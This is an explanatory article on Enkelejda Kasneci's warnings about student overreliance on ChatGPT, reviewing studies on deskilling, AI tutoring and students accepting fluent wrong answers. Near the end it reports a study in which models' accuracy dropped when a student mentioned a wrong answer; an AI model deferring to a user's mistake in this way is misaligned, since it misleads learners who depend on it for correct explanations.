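# Enkelejda Kasneci on student overreliance on ChatGPT and the erosion of critical thinking

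## Who Kasneci is and what she has said about ChatGPT in education

Enkelejda Kasneci (born 1981) is a computer scientist and professor of Human-Centered Technologies for Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she directs the TUM Center for Educational Technologies. In January 2023, two months after the chatbot ChatGPT came out, she and 22 co-authors published *ChatGPT for good?*, a commentary on what such systems could do for schools and universities. The commentary is mostly hopeful, but it also warns that students might rely on the technology too much and believe it when it is wrong. Researchers have been testing both concerns since.

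### Career

Kasneci studied how people and machines interact before she turned to education. She earned a master's degree in computer science from the University of Stuttgart in 2007 and a doctorate from the University of Tübingen in 2013, according to TUM's profile page *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*. She stayed in Tübingen until 2022, first as a postdoctoral researcher, then as head of a Perception Engineering Lab, and from December 2019 as professor of human-computer interaction. She has held her distinguished professorship in Munich since 2022.

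Much of her research is about where people look, and TUM's directory of professors still describes eye tracking and virtual and augmented reality as central to her work. Before ChatGPT, and before she turned to language models, her research on schools was mostly about attention. In 2021 she co-wrote two papers on using machine learning to assess how engaged students are in class, and another on classrooms in virtual reality.

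She also builds educational software. When the TUM Center for Educational Technologies opened, the German science news service idw reported that its guiding question was which technologies help which learners in which situations. The centre develops its own tools, including PEER, an essay tutor that runs on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. In December 2024 TUM gave its highest scientific award to Kasneci and the psychologist Tina Seidel, a co-author of the 2023 commentary, for setting up the centre. By then more than 100,000 people had used the pair's tools, according to the news page of Kasneci's chair at TUM (2026). She therefore has a professional stake in educational AI turning out well, which is relevant to both her optimism in 2023 and her later case for purpose-built tools over public ones.

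### Terms

ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict how a text is likely to continue. Given the start of a passage, the model adds a probable next piece, often only part of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, demonstrated this at *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023), an online event of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat). She typed "Angela Merkel flew to" in German and let a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, continue the sentence. It chose China on the first run and Jerusalem on the second, although the training data made Washington much likelier. The model did not look up where Merkel had actually gone, because its training had rewarded plausible continuations rather than the retrieval of facts. Weßels added that during 2023 companies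 had begun to couple such models with search engines, which somewhat changes how they produce answers.

Overreliance means depending on a model more than is warranted. A student who copies a wrong date from ChatGPT into an essay is overrelying on it, and checking facts would prevent the mistake. A student who hands in a flawless essay that ChatGPT wrote is also overrelying on it if the point of the assignment was to learn to write one, a problem that checking facts would not fix.

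Critical thinking, which Kasneci and her co-authors feared for, is the habit of analysing and judging claims and evidence for oneself before accepting a conclusion. Utrecht University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* describes it as "rational, skeptical, unbiased analysis" and includes reflection on one's own thinking. AI literacy is more specific. It means knowing how AI systems work and where they fail, and being able to use them and judge their output. Germany's state education ministers have included similar goals in their framework for schools. According to bildungsklick's *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen*, pupils should understand AI, use it purposefully and creatively, assess its results critically and weigh its opportunities against its risks.

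### The 2023 commentary

The commentary appeared as a preprint on 30 January 2023 and later that year in the journal *Learning and Individual Differences*. Thirteen of its 23 authors worked at TUM, nine at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, and one, Gjergji Kasneci, at Tübingen. The group included computer scientists, education researchers and social scientists. The authorship statement credits Enkelejda and Gjergji Kasneci with the conception and the original draft, and the other 21 with reviewing and editing. It is therefore fair to attribute the warnings to her, as well as to her co-authors.

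The text starts with opportunities. For learners it goes from primary school to professional training, with separate passages on remote learning and on people with disabilities. For teachers it covers lesson planning, marking, feedback and their own further training. A review of research since 2018 follows, and only then do the authors come to the risks, of which they list twelve:

- copyright
- bias and fairness
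- learners relying too heavily on the model
- teachers relying too heavily on it
- educators' lack of expertise
- the difficulty of telling a student's work from a machine's
- the cost of training and maintenance
- data privacy and security
- energy use and sustainability
- the cost of verifying information
- the difficulty of telling real knowledge from convincing but unverified output
- the models' limited ability to adapt to individual needs

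Each comes with proposed countermeasures, but only the third and eleventh matter here. The third is that getting information without effort could harm learners' critical thinking and problem-solving. The eleventh is that students may accept false or misleading statements without questioning them because a model's text reads like a person's.

Kasneci and her co-authors explain each warning in a couple of sentences and cite no study showing that either harm occurs. Their commentary reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it reviews deal mainly with what language models could produce or assess, such as reading-comprehension quizzes, explanations of computer code, and feedback on written answers. One found that automated feedback could cut marking effort in large courses by up to 85 percent. Another found that conversational systems could reply adequately to a student but were much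 worse than people at helping. None of the studies followed students over months of chatbot use to see how it affected their reasoning, and in January 2023 nobody had yet had a chatbot like this for that long. The warnings were forecasts by informed people, who called for "systematic and rigorous empirical research" to fill the gaps.

Kasneci and colleagues also list critical thinking among the benefits. They suggest that a model can generate questions that make primary school pupils think harder about what they read, and that university students can use it to develop critical thinking and problem-solving. For secondary school pupils, they recommend step-by-step solutions to help them understand the reasoning behind an answer. They therefore see the technology as something that might strengthen or weaken the same abilities. They never explain exactly when it would do one or the other, but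 they want the models to support learning and not replace it, and most of their countermeasures follow from that aim.

Kasneci and her co-authors conclude that the risks are "manageable". They say the commentary reflects their optimism about a transformative technology, and they offer the countermeasures as a starting point. The paper's most pessimistic sentence is about unequal access rather than overreliance. They feared that unequal access could widen the gap in education more than any earlier technology had.

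### The New York ban and the first interviews

By the time the preprint came out, New York City's Department of Education had banned ChatGPT from school devices and networks. The commentary mentions the ban in its discussion of machine-written homework. Kasneci and her co-authors expected detection software to help somewhat, but they put their long-term hopes in teaching that asks students to use the models creatively and support their writing with evidence.

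Kasneci was blunter a week later in TUM's interview *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023), published on 7 February. Asked first whether New York's ban was right, she called it the wrong way and "the easy way out". She argued that the tools were here and would get better, so people had to learn to use them constructively. She also expected them to help those who had been at a disadvantage. She said anyone with an internet connection could now learn with ChatGPT, whatever the state of their country's schools, and people who find writing hard, for instance because of a disability, could express themselves better and take more part in society.

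The interviewer then raised the worry that language learning would deteriorate. Kasneci disagreed and said such programs could improve pupils' understanding of language. The debate about cheating reminded her of the early days of Wikipedia, when people feared that most homework would be copied from the internet. She added that if a program can write the answers to an exam, we also learn something about the exam. She advised teachers who did not want to wait for finished concepts to "try out these tools" with their students while keeping a critical eye.

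The interview is more optimistic than the preprint. Kasneci does not describe ready answers weakening students' thinking as a danger of the technology. She mentions critical thinking and problem-solving when she asks whether existing teaching methods do enough to develop them, which is a criticism of schools. She does address false answers in the Wikipedia comparison, where she said that children should learn from primary school on not to rely on a single website and to back up information with sources. She was confident about equity, even though she also said that researchers still had to produce more robust findings on how language models affect learning.

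She expressed similar views in other appearances from this period. She told the Bavarian broadcaster BR24 that she took a very positive view of ChatGPT and that it would be a "Gamechanger" in education but needed a close look. An article for the German Rotary magazine was titled "More Opportunities Than Risks". *Der Spiegel*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and *Handelsblatt* also covered her views, and in 2023 she took part in a Bavarian state parliament hearing on AI in science.

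Kasneci's essay *Generative AI for all?*, written for a TUM discussion series, dates from the same phase. It carries no date, but her chair's news page, which runs from newest to oldest, places it just before a 2023 conference award. The essay credits the technology with "unbounded potential" for learning environments that fit the individual student. It lists critical thinking, creativity, collaboration and communication as the four abilities that schools should foster now that machines can take over routine tasks. Apart from a passing mention of "current limitations and challenges", it does not address whether the machines might also make critical thinking harder to acquire.

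### The 2026 didacta interview

Over the next two years Kasneci's public work moved towards teaching children about AI directly. In October 2024 she led a three-day seminar at TUM for nearly 30 third-graders. In March 2025 TUM and the Roland Berger Foundation, a German charity, presented a three-year project, which she leads scientifically, to teach 650 children from disadvantaged backgrounds to use AI responsibly and critically, starting in third grade. In June 2025 she gave a keynote titled "Can Learners Design Their Future?"

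The danger of overreliance is much more prominent in an interview Kasneci gave the journalist Roman Eisner for issue 02/2026 of the German education magazine *didacta*. *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), from the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, summarises the interview in English. It paraphrases her, so the wording may not be hers, but her general position is clear. According to the summary, AI has changed everyday school life less than the public debate suggests, because many schools lack devices, stable networks and teaching concepts. Pupils still use it informally for research, writing and homework, and Kasneci wants education to move away from this unstructured use of publicly available tools.

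The summary lists three things that can go wrong without careful design. Deskilling is the weakening or loss of a skill a person already had. Skill skipping is bypassing a step in learning, so that the skill never forms. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, which worries Kasneci when it happens before learners understand the matter themselves. In 2023, she and her co-authors had treated all of this as one of twelve risks, without distinguishing the three.

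This is a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. In 2023 she urged teachers to experiment alongside their students as a stopgap, and she was already asking for proper teaching concepts and training. Her team had also built its own essay-feedback tool by then. In February 2023 she argued against a ban and for letting classes explore public chatbots. Three years later, pupils were using those chatbots on their own, and she was arguing for systems designed around how people learn.

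Her view of equity has shifted too. In the 2023 interview, she presented ChatGPT as a help to people whom education had left behind. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, she now expects students with solid prior knowledge and a supportive home to benefit most from AI, while those who lack the basics will be more tempted to let it do the work, which could widen the gap between them. The commentary also described the risk of such a gap, but attributed it to unequal access to the technology, which a school could in principle have fixed by paying for accounts.

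## How ready answers could weaken thinking, problem-solving and writing

### The argument in section 4.3

In section 4.3 of their 2023 commentary, Kasneci and her co-authors argue that effortless answers could harm critical thinking and problem-solving. They say a model "can amplify laziness" and discourage learners from investigating for themselves and reaching their own conclusions.

The argument has four steps. Learners get answers without effort, so they investigate less. They then get less practice in weighing evidence and working out solutions, so they do worse once the tool is gone. Kasneci and colleagues state the first two steps openly and only imply the last two. The section's one reference is a 2023 paper by Pavlik, and they cite it for their advice to use the models to support learning, not for any of these steps.

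None of the steps is inevitable. A student who has ChatGPT format a bibliography loses no practice in reasoning, and might spend the time saved on a harder problem. In section 1.1 of the same paper, Kasneci and her co-authors also say that models can help build these abilities, for instance through questions about a text.

Both claims can be true if AI's effect depends on how much of the thinking students do themselves. A student who asks AI for questions about a chapter and then answers them herself thinks about it more than she otherwise would, but she thinks about it less if she also asks for the answers. Fan (2026) develops this idea in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, which reviews the experiments and separates the quality of the work people produce with AI from what they can later do without it, because one can rise while the other falls. Learning researchers have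 found that recalling material and correcting one's own mistakes often make learning last longer, even though they feel harder. If a tool takes over those parts of the task, the essay may improve while the student learns less. Fan considers this explanation strong but not yet established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but none of the experiments Fan reviews assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

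### Offloading, deskilling and skill skipping

A student's essay can illustrate the three terms from the 2026 *didacta* interview. Suppose she has to argue for or against lowering the voting age, and offloads the planning by asking ChatGPT for an outline. That may do no harm if she has planned dozens of essays before and now puts her effort into the arguments.

Suppose a student could plan a good essay in September, got every outline from ChatGPT until June, and then struggled to plan one in an exam. Losing a skill this way is deskilling, while skill skipping would mean she never learned to plan an essay because ChatGPT supplied the outlines from the start. Her exam paper might look equally bad in both cases, so a teacher would need to know what she could do in September to tell which had happened. The difference matters because she may only need practice if she has lost the skill, but she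 needs teaching if she never had it.

In *Brainrot*, a position paper on neglected AI risks, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) describe deskilling as a result of relying too much on AI and link it to cognitive offloading. Skill skipping, or never learning a skill in the first place, is a useful addition for schools because most students are still acquiring these skills. It is also the harm that most of the experiments below can detect, since the researchers had people learn something new and then tested them on it.

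### Writing

Kasneci and her co-authors do not mention writing in their 2023 warning (section 4.3), and in section 1.1 they count it among the skills that models could help to develop. Kasneci dismissed the worry about language learning in her February 2023 interview, but she was more cautious in 2026. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, she recommended that students learn to write an essay before they ask an AI system for feedback on one. Her advice implies that a student who turns to AI too early could miss out on learning to write, but it is not a prediction that students' writing will get worse.

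Researchers know more about the essays people write with AI than about how well those people write afterwards. Yizhou Fan and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment with 117 participants that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or could apply elsewhere. The ChatGPT users also monitored their own work less, a pattern the researchers called metacognitive laziness.

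Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at recalling quotations straight afterwards, and their brain activity showed weaker connectivity during the task. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that these findings concern what happened during the task and do not establish lasting damage. Only 18 volunteers went on to a session in which they switched conditions, which is too few to tell whether months of writing with ChatGPT make someone a worse writer.

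### Experiments that take the tool away

The most direct way to test the commentary's argument is to let people work with AI and then examine them without it. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed such research for its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* and concluded that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without necessarily improving their learning. According to a summary by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the advantage tends to disappear or reverse when students lose access, for instance in exams. The OECD attributes this to the loss of "productive struggle", the effort of working through difficulties oneself.

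In one of the experiments that Fan reviews, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly divided about a thousand high-school students into three groups for maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that they took alone. The third group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. Since both chatbots ran on the same model, the ready solutions probably caused the lower exam scores, which is consistent with the commentary's argument.

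Fan describes several similar results, often measured in standard deviations, which show how widely scores are spread. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation moves an average student past roughly 10 percent of the others. In trials by Liu et al. (a different team from the Maryland one discussed below), 1,222 participants did better while they had AI help, then about 0.42 standard deviations worse than others when they had to work alone. The losses came mainly from people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Shen and Tamkin found that even professional software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about it, or about 0.74 standard deviations,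 and did not save a significant amount of time.

Other researchers have found gains. Contractor and Reyes, also in Fan's review, gave 211 people a supervised test and found that earlier access to an AI assistant had raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains without it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

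Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that AI tutoring improved learning by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students who had to read on their own before using the tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who could use it from the start. They should have scored higher if early access to answers discourages effort.

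Access to AI therefore does not reliably weaken what people can do alone. How they use it seems to matter more, but this is hard to prove because in most of these experiments people chose whether to ask for solutions or explanations. Those who asked for explanations may have been better or keener students to begin with.

In everyday use, many students ask chatbots for finished work. According to Fan, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, analysed 574,740 student conversations and classified nearly half as direct requests with minimal engagement. That analysis did not measure whether the students learned less. Rismanchian and colleagues had better evidence on this from 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell in supervised tests of what they remembered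 and rose in unsupervised ones. These findings closely match the commentary's argument, but the researchers did not assign students to use ChatGPT, and other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### The tutoring trials of 2026

Several teams reported in 2026 on AI tutors added to ordinary school and university courses. The worst result came from the University of Maryland, which wanted to study its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Fifteen of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues analysed the results for 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in sections of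 the same course without it. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

Ready answers probably did not cause this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole effect on grades came from the users, each of them would have had to lose roughly 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Homework scores would be expected to rise if students had been copying good answers, but they did not. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead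 of giving it. The trial is a reason to be careful about adding such a tool to a course, but it is weak evidence that ready answers damage learning.

Teachers had a much larger role in a trial in Sierra Leone, which Google and Fab AI describe in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. In half of the classrooms, teachers set the goals for a lesson, had students work in pairs with Google's chatbot Gemini, and then led a discussion of what they had learned. After eight weeks, these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others on a test that an outside company had designed and administered. Only 5 percent of the conversations focused on getting ready answers, and Gemini gave direct solutions in about 2 percent of its messages. Google makes Gemini, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison classes carried on with their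 usual lessons, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the pair work and discussion.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the learning website Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Access to the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. The pupils seldom used the tutor. The median pupil messaged it in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

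*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment in the same district, in which more than 6,000 pupils used a maths practice program with or without an AI tutor. Some pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, so after getting help with one question they still had to solve the next ones themselves. In this group, pupils with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on a question, asked a week later, about the first exercise they had practised. The difference was only marginally significant.

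The best evidence that AI can help students do better on work they complete without it comes from a trial with 7,200 students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would start using them first. On supervised exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and the courses were mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The researchers also excluded classes whose exams were not secure against AI, a decision they made only after registering their plan,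 though it made the test more relevant to what students could do alone.

These trials test the effect of adding an AI tutor at a school or university, which is not quite what the commentary warned about. University students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ChatGPT at home, so the trials cannot show how years of ready answers from a public chatbot affect students' abilities.

### Grades and critical thinking

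These studies also provide little evidence about critical thinking. The Maryland study looked mainly at course grades, and the Sierra Leone and Tennessee studies used maths tests, which cover problem-solving in one subject. Li and colleagues used exam scores. A good exam may require critical thinking, but none of the teams reported it as a separate outcome.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. The test that followed included questions on applying and evaluating what they had learned. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9, a difference just short of statistical significance. The ChatGPT users did clearly worse on two of these questions. On one of them, 57 percent interpreted a nutrition label correctly, compared with 95 percent of the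 Google users.

The participants' diaries also fit the prediction that people with ready answers investigate less. ChatGPT users described browsing in 9 percent of their entries, compared with 44 percent for Google users, and checking a claim against another source in 3 percent, compared with 19 percent. But only 35 people finished the study, 14 of them in the ChatGPT group. The researchers also suggest that ChatGPT users may have done poorly on the nutrition label simply because they had seen fewer real labels. They may have lacked examples rather than the ability to think critically.

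In a survey that Jolakoski and colleagues cite, Gerlich found that people who use AI more tend to offload more of their thinking and do worse on measures of critical thinking. Gerlich collected the data at a single point in time, so it is unclear which came first. People who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often, or something else, such as a lack of time, may lead to both.

The same caution applies to encouraging results. Barshay describes another study by Liu, in which Arizona middle-schoolers who regularly used an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the regular users may simply have been more motivated.

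### Students with little prior knowledge

Kasneci expects the students who know least to be the most tempted to let AI do their work, and there are good reasons to agree. A student who does not understand quadratic equations finds the exercise harder, so a ready answer from ChatGPT saves more effort. That student is also less likely to know which step they have skipped. A student who understands the equations can ask ChatGPT to check one step and will probably notice if the explanation makes no sense.

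The Sierra Leone trial supports her prediction that AI could widen the gap between students, but not this explanation for it. The gain from the Gemini lessons was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation by which a student's initial maths skills exceeded the average. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The weaker students seem to have gained very little rather than lost anything, and few students asked for ready answers. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading ability and digital skills are the main barriers for students who start behind.

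The Maryland results are closer to what Kasneci describes, although they are hard to interpret because so few students used the assistant. Liu and colleagues estimated that grades fell more than twice as much among students who were the first in their family to attend university. But that is a measure of family background, and these students may know as much about a subject as anyone else. Students with the lowest high-school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, but the differences were not always statistically significant.

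The pupils using the program in the two-year Tennessee trial were all behind in maths, so they were the kind of students Kasneci worries about. Most made little use of the tutor, which would not give them the answers. Oreopoulos and Low did not test whether they would have relied on one that gave answers.

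## How students come to accept false answers that sound right

### Why a fluent error is hard to see

In Section 4.11 of their 2023 commentary, Kasneci and colleagues feared that students would believe wrong answers because the answers read like a person's writing. Section 4.3 describes a different harm, which could come from correct answers.

ChatGPT is trained to produce plausible text, so its wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones. A classmate who doesn't understand a topic tends to hesitate or become vague, and people learn to treat that as a warning. A student reading ChatGPT's answer often gets no such warning. She could check the answer, but she probably asked ChatGPT to save time. If the topic is new to her, she also doesn't know enough to notice the error.

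Some errors in LLM feedback are easy for students to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines LLM feedback on statistics exams, gives the example of a student who enters €0.30 instead of 30 cents. Most students would soon realise that their answer was right, even if it was marked wrong. The greater concern in the paper is wrong explanations in convincing language, which can "silently" give students false concepts.

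In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) tested how much good writing misleads people. They showed 102 physics students three questions with four answers each and said that ChatGPT had written all the answers. The researchers had actually written one answer to each question, and only that one was fully correct. The students found the answers about equally well written, but on the two easier questions they rated the correct one as the most accurate. The hardest question was why paper scraps in a glass of stirred water gather in the middle of the bottom. Most students had not seen it before, and they rated one of ChatGPT's flawed answers as highly as the correct one. Students who thought they knew more about a question were better at telling the answers apart.

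Students may, however, miss flaws even when they have covered the topic in class. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*, Sadidi and Prestel (2024) had 39 trainee physics teachers judge a lesson plan by ChatGPT. All of them noticed that it set learning goals a teacher could not measure, such as "understand". But 38 missed that its tasks lacked any real-world context, although their introductory course had covered both points.

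### Physics students with ChatGPT or Google

*Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what students do with such answers. Kasneci took no part in the study, but two of the researchers, Jochen Kuhn and Stefan Küchemann, had also co-written the commentary. The team gave 39 students of physics and related subjects half an hour to solve four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 12 could use Google. The groups did not differ significantly on a physics test beforehand.

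The ChatGPT users scored 1.04 out of 12 points on average and the Google users 1.83, a statistically significant difference. Twelve ChatGPT users and one Google user got no points. Students pasted the question unchanged into ChatGPT in 42 percent of cases and into Google in 4 percent. The ChatGPT users took 62 percent of their final answers from its replies. One said afterwards, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

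Students could also rate ChatGPT's replies. They rated 47 percent as good, but physicists judged only about 22 percent to be correct. Krupp and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 57 percent. Their other figures are consistent with this only if it means the share of approved replies that were wrong, not the share of wrong replies that students approved. In that case, students approved roughly a third of the wrong replies and 91 percent of the correct ones. Although they caught many errors, most of the replies they approved were wrong because ChatGPT made so many.

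The comparison with Google is less reliable. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and nine of the 12 Google users took part online while all the ChatGPT users came in person. ChatGPT could not solve the problems directly, and the researchers later conceded that the problems might have been too hard to show how students normally use it. It also makes more sense to paste a long question into a chatbot than into a search engine, so the difference in copying does not necessarily mean that the ChatGPT users thought less.

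In the 2024 version of *Unreflected Acceptance*, the researchers argue that their conclusions will hold for later models because students would still trust the answers too much. That may be true, but they tested only one model, and most of its answers were wrong.

### Whether students notice errors

In a later study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot that made deliberate mistakes, so they knew exactly which errors there were to find. (Li, Bray and colleagues, who ran the trial at 19 universities, are a different team.) The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could check an online textbook and search engines. They could also report problems with a button and earned a small bonus for doing so.

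Participants had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the institute where lead researcher Tiffany Li works. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice results suggest that many did not notice. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who didn't. The researchers planted errors in the topics participants were practising, so occasional mistakes in ordinary use would probably do less damage.

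The participants' explanations fit the commentary's concern well. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to help a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew more than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of the errors.

How a chatbot words its answers also affects whether learners accept its mistakes. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners were better at spotting faulty logic when the answers were shorter. Learners also adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't help learners decide which ones to check.

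Younger pupils do not seem to judge answers any better. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied how middle-school pupils used ChatGPT for science tasks. AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*, which summarises the results, reports that the 63 pupils rated 71.4 percent of the low-quality answers as clear and useful. Only 22 percent of the pupils asked any follow-up questions in six tasks. Low-quality answers are not always false, so these ratings do not quite show whether pupils noticed errors.

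*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT as a Computer Programming Teaching Assistant* (2025) reports that programming students struggled to tell whether ChatGPT's feedback was correct unless both the feedback and the code were simple, even though being able to run their code should make checking easier. Some believed ChatGPT when it wrongly identified faults. Others distrusted its feedback because it was confusing or included no code, though neither shows that feedback is wrong.

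Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) surveyed 225 computing students between February and April for *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*. Of those who answered the question, 83.87 percent said they had received incorrect or misleading answers. The researchers report that 166 people completed this part of the survey, but their percentages fit a group of 31 much better, so the exact figure is doubtful.

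They also asked students which strategy they found most effective for getting useful results. Only 16 of the 111 strategies involved verification, and in the example they quote, a student uses an LLM to check answers rather than checking the LLM's output. Many students may verify answers without thinking of it as a way to get useful results. The survey suggests that checking isn't the first thing students think of, but it doesn't measure how often they check or how many errors they miss.

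In Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 63 final-year computer engineering students were asked directly how they recognise false answers.

Slightly under half of their comments described some form of checking, and in 30 percent of those cases the students checked by questioning the same model again. The other comments described judging by impression, such as noticing that an answer is illogical or "talks nonsense". Judging by impression works for clumsy errors, but not for the convincing ones the commentary warned about. Some students also believed that a model looks up its answers in a database, which could make a fluent answer seem better founded than it is.

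Two studies give a more favourable picture. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students answered quiz questions with ChatGPT's help. They followed wrong advice to a wrong answer in about 4 percent of attempts. Under-reliance, in which they ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong, was more common, at 14.6 percent. But the 4 percent is a share of all attempts, including the many in which ChatGPT was right, so it does not show how often students resisted wrong advice.

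Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, had 20 trainee physics teachers attempt a difficult problem about electric fields and then ask a chatbot to solve it. After one reading, 16 leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something first, and four did not accept it. Those who had made progress on their own checked things like signs and units, while many of the others were cautious because they couldn't follow the integrals. All 20 solutions were correct, so the study shows that students can be careful but doesn't show whether they can find errors. The trainees had also just written down how they would judge a classmate's solution, which few students do before using ChatGPT at home.

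### What better models change

Models have become much more accurate since Krupp and colleagues ran their test. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which GPT-4 typically got 11 of 26 questions about motion graphs right and GPT-5 got 24. The correct solutions in Suárez and González's class came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though neither was its maker's strongest model.

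These results are from introductory physics, but students ask about many other subjects. Nearly a quarter of the specific complaints that Shoufan and Esmaeil collected in autumn 2025 were about wrong or invented sources, although a few students said newer models made fewer errors.

More accurate models could reduce the number of false answers students accept, even if students stop checking. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers a student receives are wrong and she accepts half of those, or 10. The assumed acceptance rate is close to the 52.1 percent that Puppart and Aru found in an Estonian experiment. If a better model gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong and she stays equally careful, she accepts 1 false answer. If errors become so rare that she stops checking, she accepts nearly 2.

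Even then she is much better off than with 10 wrong answers. She used to accept half of the wrong answers and can at most accept all of them, so a model that makes fewer than half as many errors will leave her with fewer false beliefs however careless she becomes, provided she asks the same number of questions. If she asked 500 questions instead of 100, the better model would give her 490 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and without checking she would accept nearly all of the wrong ones.

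Students would plausibly check answers less as models improve. In Tiffany Li's study, participants who trusted the chatbot more reported fewer errors, and people have good reason to trust a model that is nearly always right. But none of these studies followed students while their models improved, so nobody has shown that this happens.

The calculation also assumes errors are equally likely for everyone. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a test of five models in a simulated educational setting, where accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer. A student with a misconception may therefore get more wrong answers than average and is also less likely to notice them. *VArsity* (2025), a study of power engineering problems, found rapid improvement between GPT-4 and the later model o1, but the remaining logical errors were often similar to students'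 own. Such errors could be particularly hard for students to spot.

### Why correct answers are not enough

Students who use a more accurate model pick up fewer false beliefs, but they still miss the practice of doing the work themselves. O'Brien and colleagues saw this in a class of first-year physics students at Virginia Tech. The students used LLMs to learn how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch when its source or the listener moves. Nearly all of them got the right answer, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. They then tried a second problem, in which the source was moving instead of the listener, with their notes but without an LLM. Most got it wrong, though many still seemed confident.

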